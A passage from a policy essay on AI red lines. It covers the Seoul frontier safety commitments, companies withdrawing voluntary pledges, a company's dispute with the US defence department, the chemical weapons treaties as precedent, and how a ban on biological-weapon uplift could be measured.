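In May 2024, after the EU adopted the AI Act but before its first bans took effect, sixteen companies offered limits of their own by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit in Seoul. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, Zhipu (now Z.ai) in China, and two organizations from the Middle East among the signatories. More joined over the following months, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

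Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a law firm's summary, sets out what the companies agreed to. Each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it measured the risks of its most capable models and defining the thresholds at which it would consider those risks intolerable unless reduced. If a company could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. Companies were to give details of their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

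The last promise is the closest the industry has come to accepting a red line on capabilities. A company that kept it would have to abandon a model no matter how much the model could earn. But the company sets the threshold, measures its own model against it, and judges whether its safeguards are adequate.

These choices also make it hard to compare companies' thresholds. One company might regard the risk of biological weapons as intolerable once its model correctly answers 80 per cent of a set of expert laboratory questions, while another might wait until a trial shows that beginners complete dangerous procedures more often with the model's help. The same model could cross the first threshold but not the second, and there is no way to convert one into the other. Even two companies with identical tests could reach opposite decisions, because one might trust a filter on the model's answers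 that the other thinks is easy to get round.

At the summit, twenty-seven nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks, for instance by helping someone to build biological or chemical weapons (the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). Two years later, Schwab and colleagues found that none of the twenty jurisdictions they studied had a prohibition that took effect at a defined level of capability.

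The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites the Seoul commitments as proof that major AI companies have acknowledged the need for red lines. The companies did agree that some risks are intolerable, but they did not agree on a common limit or give anyone the power to enforce one, both of which the campaign wants.

### Pledges that companies withdrew

A company can also withdraw a promise it made only to itself and the public. In February 2025 Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance. A year later Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development.

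Google had pledged to avoid certain uses of AI. Keeping that pledge meant giving up some sales to armed forces and security agencies, but Google could still build any models it liked. Anthropic's commitment concerned capabilities and put much more at risk, because a pause would have held back the models its whole business depends on while its competitors continued.

Anthropic's decision is therefore close to what the model of two racing companies predicts, in which a company that stops alone earns the least. But the decision was about stopping unilaterally, and a company may refuse to stop by itself and still prefer a rule that stops everybody, as DuPont did with CFCs. Anthropic's decision is consistent with that preference, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would accept such a rule.

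Anthropic's lack of a commitment to pause is harder to reconcile with the promise it made in Seoul. Freshfields summarizes that promise as a duty not to develop a model whose risks the signatory cannot control, regardless of what other companies do. If Anthropic ever reached that point, it would have to stop even if no other company did. Without a commitment to pause, it could keep the promise only if it always found safeguards that were adequate by its own judgment.

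Google's change is harder to explain by competition over safety, because limiting sales to the military doesn't make a company's models less capable, though it does leave contracts to other companies. The two reversals suggest that a voluntary red line lasts until what it excludes, such as a class of customers or the next generation of models, becomes important to the company's business.

### When the customer objects to the line

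In 2026, Anthropic defended other limits in a dispute with the US Department of Defense. It did not want the department to use its AI for domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use companies' AI without such restrictions.

Premise 5 assumes that governments want a prohibition and companies may resist it. In this case, a company kept to the prohibition while a government pushed against it. The model of racing companies leaves out customers, but one can be added. In the example with a penalty of 5, a company earned 8 if both held back and 7 if it alone crossed the line. If a customer paid 2 more for unrestricted use, the 7 would become 9 and crossing would again be worthwhile. If that customer is also the government responsible for imposing the penalty, it may not impose one.

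Member states wrote exceptions into the AI Act for a similar reason. In both cases, a state wanted to use the technology that campaigners were asking it to forbid.

The department has a respectable argument. An elected government, unlike a private supplier, answers to voters and courts for what its armed forces do. If each supplier could decide which lawful operations to support, companies would be making defence policy. This argument is strongest where the law is already clear. The talks in Geneva showed that the law on autonomous weapons is not clear, so a supplier's refusal may be the only limit on them.

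The limit is also fragile, because a customer that dislikes one company's terms can look for another supplier. It binds only as long as enough capable developers insist on it. A statute would bind the department whichever company it bought from. It would also avoid the awkwardness of a company telling a government what it may do, but the legislature would have to pass a ban that its armed forces did not want.

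In 2026, Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and weapons at the risk of losing one very large customer, but it did not keep its commitment to pause, which would have put its position among the leading developers at risk. A company can care sincerely about both commitments and still keep only the one that puts less of its business at risk.

### The employees who signed

Several senior people at leading AI companies have signed the Global Call. The published list of signatories includes Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Ian Goodfellow, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind; and Jason Clinton, who heads information security at Anthropic. Peter Norvig is listed with titles at both Google and Stanford.

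They signed as individuals. The list of organizations does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and Z.ai is the only well-known developer of large language models on it. Z.ai has therefore endorsed both the Seoul commitments and the campaign for governments to enforce similar ones. Common limits could appeal to a company behind the leaders for commercial as well as moral reasons, because a cap on the most capable models would restrain its strongest competitors first, but there is no evidence that this motivated Z.ai.

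Pachocki and the other signatories went further than the Seoul promises by endorsing outside enforcement. The call they signed asks governments to build on companies' voluntary commitments and enforce them, and to hold all providers of advanced AI to shared thresholds. But it leaves the red lines themselves to later negotiation, so no signatory has accepted a limit on any particular model.

The executives who urged a slowdown in November 2026 wanted to go further than the Global Call. Nvidia's opposition to a slowdown is unsurprising, since it sells chips to the whole industry. A rule that binds every AI developer equally protects each of them from the others, but Nvidia would only lose sales.

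### What companies resist

AI companies do not seem to oppose all prohibitions. The largest ones apparently did not fight the ban on social scoring, and industry members of the expert group helped propose one. Companies also do not always object to a rule because it is binding. A ban that applies to everyone can suit a company better than a promise that restricts only itself, and Google and Anthropic gave up limits they had adopted voluntarily.

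The commercial cost of compliance explains more. Companies have accepted prohibitions on things they hardly sell and have withdrawn or contested limits that affected their main products. Google and Microsoft worked hardest against duties that would have applied to every general-purpose model they released. This is ordinary commercial behavior, and militaries did much the same in the previous negotiations when they gave up blinding lasers and kept their drones.

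The definition and enforcement of a red line determine how much a party gives up by agreeing to it. A ban on manipulation would not affect an advertiser if "manipulation" covered only what criminals do, but it would cost the advertiser a great deal if it covered personalized advertising. The advertiser can therefore support the ban sincerely and still spend heavily to influence the definition. Developers could similarly promise in Seoul never to exceed an intolerable risk because each of them would decide what was intolerable.

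A harder test would be whether a company names a specific capability it could profitably develop, lets an outside body measure it, and holds back if the result is unfavorable. The Seoul signatories supplied thresholds but no outside body to measure against them, while the employees who signed the Global Call asked for such a body but did not name a threshold. Governments could combine the two by choosing a limit that several developers have already published, assigning an evaluator to it, and asking those developers whether they would accept the result.

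## Whether prohibitions lead to positive standards

Premise 6 of the case for starting with prohibitions is that governments will find it easier to agree on positive standards once they have agreed on a ban. These standards include the test, the pass mark and the access to models that an evaluator needs to check AI models against a company's published limit. No international ban on AI is old enough to show whether the premise is true. The closest precedent is chemical weapons, which states first agreed not to use in war and much later put under inspection.

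### What a first ban could make easier

Governments that keep a small promise to each other may come to trust each other with a larger one. How much trust they gain depends on whether they would notice a breach. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is reliable. A reliable rival never breaks the ban, and an unreliable one breaks it in half of all years. If the government detected every breach, three years without detecting one would raise its confidence from 50 to 89 per cent. If it detected only one breach in ten, three years without detecting one would raise its confidence to only 54 per cent. A ban that nobody can check builds little trust even when everyone obeys it. Neither the United States nor China can check the other's promise about nuclear launch.

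A ban can also create a forum for further talks, since treaties usually bring regular meetings. The ban on blinding lasers helped bring talks on autonomous weapons to the convention under which the ban was adopted, but that convention's consensus rule has since let a few states delay the talks.

Agreed definitions would save later negotiators time, but the campaign for red lines has not produced them so far. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* reports on meetings in Geneva in July 2026, ten months after the Global Call for AI Red Lines was launched. Participants still wanted a shared understanding of what a red line is. They thought it should be based on human rights law and the knowledge of the communities that AI affects. Most of the recurring subjects in the Global Call's workshops, such as cyberattacks and weapons, come from security policy instead.

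Campaigners would also gain a text to cite. Mexico, for example, quoted the Lima sentence on nuclear launch in its 2025 UN resolution. But the United States voted against that resolution, so a government can stand by a sentence and still reject proposals based on it.

### How a first ban could get in the way

A shared prohibition has to be acceptable to the least willing party, and the others may then treat it as the most that anyone can ask of them. The research agenda *AI Red Lines* shows how this could happen. It warns that companies can "move the goalposts" when their limits lack measurable definitions, so it proposes merging the limits that the main developers have published. Campaigners could then say that all of these developers already support the result.

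Suppose three developers would stop once 10, 20 and 40 per cent of novices, respectively, could complete a dangerous laboratory task with a model's help. The strictest limit that all three already accept is 40 per cent. If governments wrote that number into law, competition would give the two stricter developers a reason to relax their own limits, and they could do so without breaking the law.

Parties to a treaty can usually adopt stricter rules than it requires, and they can tighten the treaty later, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did. But those parties had scheduled reviews of the science, and companies expected to sell substitutes for the restricted chemicals. Parties are more likely to do only what a treaty requires if stricter rules would cost them money and they haven't planned a review.

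Negotiating a ban also takes time and attention from other problems. On 18 February 2026, AI Safety Connect held a workshop in New Delhi that built on the Global Call. The same day, several digital-rights groups, many of them from Asia, Africa and Latin America, held a round table there called "Redlines to Baselines". Shobhit S. and Sanjay (2026) set out the round table's argument in *AI Governance from the South*. They think mainstream AI governance concentrates on forbidding particular uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, and neglects who controls the chips, data and cloud services behind AI, the workers who produce it, and the water and energy that data centres consume.

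The round table proposed "baselines", which are requirements that apply to AI from the extraction of raw materials to the finished product. Red lines mark where someone breaches them. One baseline is fair access to computing power and data for companies, public institutions and researchers, and the matching red line forbids exclusive control that shuts newcomers out. This reverses premise 6, because the positive standard comes first and the prohibition follows from it.

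Governments would probably find these baselines harder to agree on than a ban on AI-designed pathogens, since the baselines would take market power from the companies and countries that have it. The critics therefore worry that if governments agree on bans first, they may consider the work done and never return to the baselines. The Future Society helped to organize both the Global Call and the Delhi round table, so it at least thought it could pursue both bans and baselines.

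People may also take a ban as approval of whatever it leaves out. This fear helped defeat the cloning treaty, and the history of chemical weapons gives it some support.

### From a ban on gas to a treaty with inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is about a page long, while the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, is well over a hundred pages with its annexes.

| | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 |
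|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Using gas or germs in war | Developing, making, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons |
| Reservations | Many parties kept the right to reply in kind | None to the main text |
| Existing stocks | No rule | Owners must declare and destroy them |
| Chemical industry | No rule | Plants must declare certain chemicals and accept inspections |
| Organization | None | A permanent one in The Hague, with its own inspectors |

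Because so many parties had reserved the right to retaliate, the protocol was in practice a promise not to use gas first. Governments that wanted to be able to retaliate needed their own gas, and the protocol did not stop them from making it. States eventually declared and destroyed stocks of more than 72,000 tonnes, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s. All four countries had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which had no inspectors and set no penalties for violations. UN specialists confirmed in 1984 that Iranian soldiers had been injured by chemical weapons, but the Security Council took two more years to name Iraq as the user.

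The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention covers some chemicals that also have peaceful uses. Phosgene, for example, killed many soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. The convention therefore treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. To make this rule workable, the convention lists chemicals and sets thresholds for each list. A site that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year must declare it, and inspectors may visit the larger producers. The ban takes up one article, and most of the remaining text sets positive standards for applying it.

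### Whether the first ban caused the second

In the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states promised to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, but for years the Soviet Union would not accept intrusive inspections. The United States proposed short-notice inspections in 1984, and Mikhail Gorbachev's government agreed to them in 1987. In 1990 the two countries agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stocks.

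Iraq had meanwhile shown that a smaller country could build an arsenal with chemicals and equipment bought abroad. In 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with gas in the town of Halabja. Chemical companies did not want a reputation for supplying such attacks, and they helped governments work out how to inspect a factory without exposing its secrets. After the Gulf War of 1991 the United States stopped claiming a right to retaliate with gas.

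The protocol helped by giving the UN a rule under which to investigate Iraq. In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris, reaffirmed the protocol and called for a full treaty. Campaigners and diplomats therefore had a text to cite, as premise 6 predicts. But the protocol's failures probably did more for the convention than its successes, since Iraq's attacks showed the limits of a ban on use. Trust from decades of compliance contributed little to the convention.

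Two comparisons also suggest that the first ban was not the main cause. The 1925 protocol covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the results were quite different: biological weapons still have no inspectors, because talks on adding them failed in 2001. With nuclear weapons, states set up inspection before the main prohibition. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 and was already inspecting some reactors when states agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, which relies on its inspectors. No general ban on using nuclear weapons came before the agency or the treaty.

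An early ban is therefore not enough to produce inspections, and is not always necessary for them. The two chemical weapons treaties were also 68 years apart, which makes them an awkward precedent for a campaign that wanted an enforceable agreement within fifteen months. The campaign seems to recognize this, because its plan resembles the 1993 convention more than the 1925 protocol. The campaign says any treaty should combine a list of prohibitions with auditable verification and an independent oversight body.

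### Applying a ban on models that help make biological weapons

A ban on a capability has a further problem that does not depend on history. Nobody can apply it until someone can measure the capability. Take a rule that no company may release an AI model that substantially helps a novice make a biological weapon. Almost every government would support that sentence. To find out whether a particular model breaks it, officials would have to do at least the following:

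1. Define a novice and choose a task. A school leaver and a biology graduate need different help. Volunteers cannot make a real weapon, so the officials have to pick harmless laboratory work that resembles the dangerous kind.
2. Choose a comparison. In an uplift study, one group of volunteers works with the model and another without it. The second group might have textbooks, a search engine or last year's AI models.
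3. Recruit enough people. Suppose 5 of 100 volunteers succeed without the model and 9 of 100 with it. Chance could easily produce that gap. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise from 5 to 9 per cent, the study would need about 630 people in each group.
4. Decide how much help is substantial. A model might raise success from 1 to 4 per cent on a hard task and from 40 to 55 per cent on an easier one. The first increase is larger as a ratio, the second in percentage points.
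5. Choose the version to test. The company's filters may block dangerous answers, but someone with a copy of the model may be able to remove them.
6. Appoint people to run the test, get them access to the model, and give somebody the power to stop the release.

The choice of comparison group could make the ban ineffective. Suppose "substantially" means doubling the success rate, and the comparison group may use any model already on sale. Six models in a row could each raise the success rate by 30 per cent over the one before, taking it from 5 to about 24 per cent, without any of them breaking the rule.

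The objection does not rule out Segerie's suggestion that governments agree on the wording of the ban first and leave the standards to a technical body. But until those standards exist, companies can't tell from the ban which models they may not release.

Negotiators can borrow little from existing law. Some of the prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues mapped concern what a system can do, but none specifies a measured level of capability at which it applies. They found no binding duty outside the EU for developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate AI can act on their findings. They argue that countries can close such gaps domestically before anyone agrees internationally on which capabilities to prohibit, which would put positive standards before prohibitions.

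### What the Athens Roundtable asked for

Experts who favour red lines have also found that prohibitions depend on positive standards. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarizes the London workshop in the Global Call's series, held in December 2025 at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and law. Many participants thought that red lines could become "purely symbolic" unless someone could verify compliance. They wanted common international standards for testing AI systems, and tamper-proof records so that companies could not change their account of a model after release.

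The summary reports "strong consensus" on making companies submit their models to independent evaluation before release. It presents the specific red lines more cautiously, as ideas that gathered notable support without full consensus. So even at a meeting about prohibitions, the participants seem to have agreed at least as firmly on a positive standard. (The Future Society helped launch the Global Call, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate this.)

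One proposal was for governments to set the acceptable level of risk and license private certifiers to check models against it. A company that failed the check could lose its licence to operate. The participants also thought that campaigners would have to build coalitions before governments could manage dangers that cross borders. They would start with public purchasing rules, model laws that countries could adapt, and enforcement of existing consumer and data protection law, rather than wait for a treaty.

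However, the summary also supports the opposite order of agreement. It says participants widely agreed that work on lasting enforcement could begin only after governments had set red lines and some basic commitments, which is almost exactly premise 6. The two views are compatible if a rough prohibition gives engineers a target and their tests then make it precise, but they conflict if governments won't sign a prohibition until they know how others will test it. The American rejection of the biological weapons protocol suggests that some won't.

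*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of an expert workshop, treats red lines and intolerable-risk thresholds as an emerging area. It cites company frameworks in which reaching a threshold triggers a pause in deployment or tighter security. It also cites an example from biology, the American Fink Report of 2004, which called for scientists to review seven kinds of experiment before they went ahead, rather than for a ban on them.

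*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes another meeting in May, this one on verification. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could produce trustworthy evidence about an AI system without unrestricted access to it. One method was the zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. If such methods work on large models, they could ease the conflict between inspection and trade secrets that troubled the drug industry.

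### Why a ban on use can begin with less

Supporters of starting with prohibitions can reply that much of this applies only to bans on capabilities. The Geneva Protocol banned use, and the main powers mostly complied with it on the battlefields of the Second World War, although it had no list of chemicals and no inspectors. The EU was likewise able to ban social scoring before it had technical standards for recruitment software. A judge can decide whether a benefits office scored people unfairly by looking at how it treated them, without measuring what its software could do.

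The reply is sound for uses that leave visible traces. Gas injures people in ways that doctors recognize, and someone who loses a benefit because of a score may find out and complain. Other uses, such as secret surveillance or an AI system's influence on nuclear command, are harder to see, so a ban on them needs inspectors or disclosure rules nearly as much as a ban on capability does.

But this reply gives premise 6 little support. If a ban on use works without tests and inspectors, the parties have little reason to create them. A ban on social scoring, for example, does not require anyone to learn how to measure a model's knowledge of biology. The easiest bans to start with may therefore be the least likely to lead to standards for the most capable models. They could still produce trust or a useful forum, but the technical work would have to begin separately.

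### Other places to start

Some proponents of very strict limits would not begin with a prohibition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) aims for a ban on training AI models above a set amount of computing power, but its plan starts with transparency, research on verification and coalition-building. The United States and China would first notify each other of large training runs and adopt verified limits only later. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, calls for a slowdown first, to allow time for independent evaluation and incident monitoring, with binding rules later. It notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have thresholds for extra caution but no common benchmark.

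Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development at present (Trager 2026). He proposes starting with an international body to set safety standards, modelled partly on the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering. The G7 countries created the task force in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It assesses countries' laws and regulators rather than inspecting banks, and it lists countries that fall short. Banks then avoid the listed countries. Its membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

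An AI body could work similarly. Members would write its standards into their own laws and could refuse to trade AI products, chips or chipmaking machines with countries that did not. The body could check members' laws by reading them, and companies partly through data from the firms that supply their computing power. Trager thinks governments could set it up within months.

This plan would introduce prohibitions and positive standards together. The body might forbid developing models that pose serious biological dangers and also require companies to accept outside evaluation. Trager has signed the Global Call, so he evidently sees no conflict between the two efforts. His biological ban would need the same tests and pass marks as any other, but an organization would exist to write and revise them after an incident.

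Trager expects the United States and China to join, especially if their trading partners do. This may be optimistic, because the task force can threaten a country with losing access to the world's banks, but the United States itself has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to The Korea Times. It depends on foreign suppliers, such as the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, but the suppliers' governments would have to be willing to use that dependence against the United States, whose president has rejected global regulation of AI.

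Lawyers have suggested starting from rules that already exist. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, respond to warnings from the heads of AI companies by calling for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, formed the Oxford Process with other lawyers during the COVID-19 pandemic because groups working on new norms "were all stalemated", as he is quoted saying in Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. The Oxford Process publishes statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations against targets such as hospitals and elections. More than 100 experts signed each statement, and the group plans to take up AI.

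This approach relies on the idea that most international rules are general enough to cover new technology. An article in Just Security cites the International Court of Justice, which held that the law of war applies to all weapons, whatever technology they use. On this view, governments need not agree on a first ban because they already have several. The Biological Weapons Convention obliges its parties to prevent anyone on their territory from developing biological weapons. A lawyer could argue that a government fails in this duty if it lets a company release a model that gives people instructions for making them.

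For biological and chemical weapons, some participants at the Athens Roundtable preferred interpreting existing treaties to cover AI, because negotiating a new treaty might produce weaker rules. This approach avoids a dispute over whether to have a ban at all. But a statement by 100 lawyers does not bind any government, and interpretation cannot establish how much help from a model is too much. The duty to prevent would exist from the start, but the test for a breach would still have to come from elsewhere.

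Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, doubts that any new agreement in this area is realistic. He wrote after American researchers used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria, prompting more calls for a treaty. He argues that the parties must first share a sense of the danger, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban missile crisis. They must then agree that the danger requires action, and keep the number of negotiators small. He sees none of these conditions in place yet. China seems to believe that it can manage the risks without pausing development, and the United Nations has too many members to be a good starting point.

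Lewis also expects governments to choose thresholds that suit them. In past talks on conventional weapons, he writes, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. A government could do the same with AI by proposing a limit just above its own best model and just below its rival's. The technical work of turning a ban into thresholds would then reopen the political dispute the ban was supposed to settle.

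Lewis thinks political will has to come before either prohibitions or standards. The 1972 convention on biological weapons is a partial counterexample. No event like the Cuban missile crisis preceded it, and governments accepted it largely because they thought the weapons had little military use. Lewis argues that biological weapons are unpredictable and may infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this. That should make states more willing to renounce AI help with such weapons, although it is less likely to deter a terrorist who is willing to die.

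Lewis's point about inspection is harder to answer. Brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons, and earlier negotiators considered restrictions on breweries. An AI model that helps design medicines may be just as hard to separate from one that helps design pathogens. States might therefore sign a ban and still fail to agree on how to verify compliance, as they did after the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Lewis would start by asking what needs to be added to existing agreements such as that convention to deal with AI.
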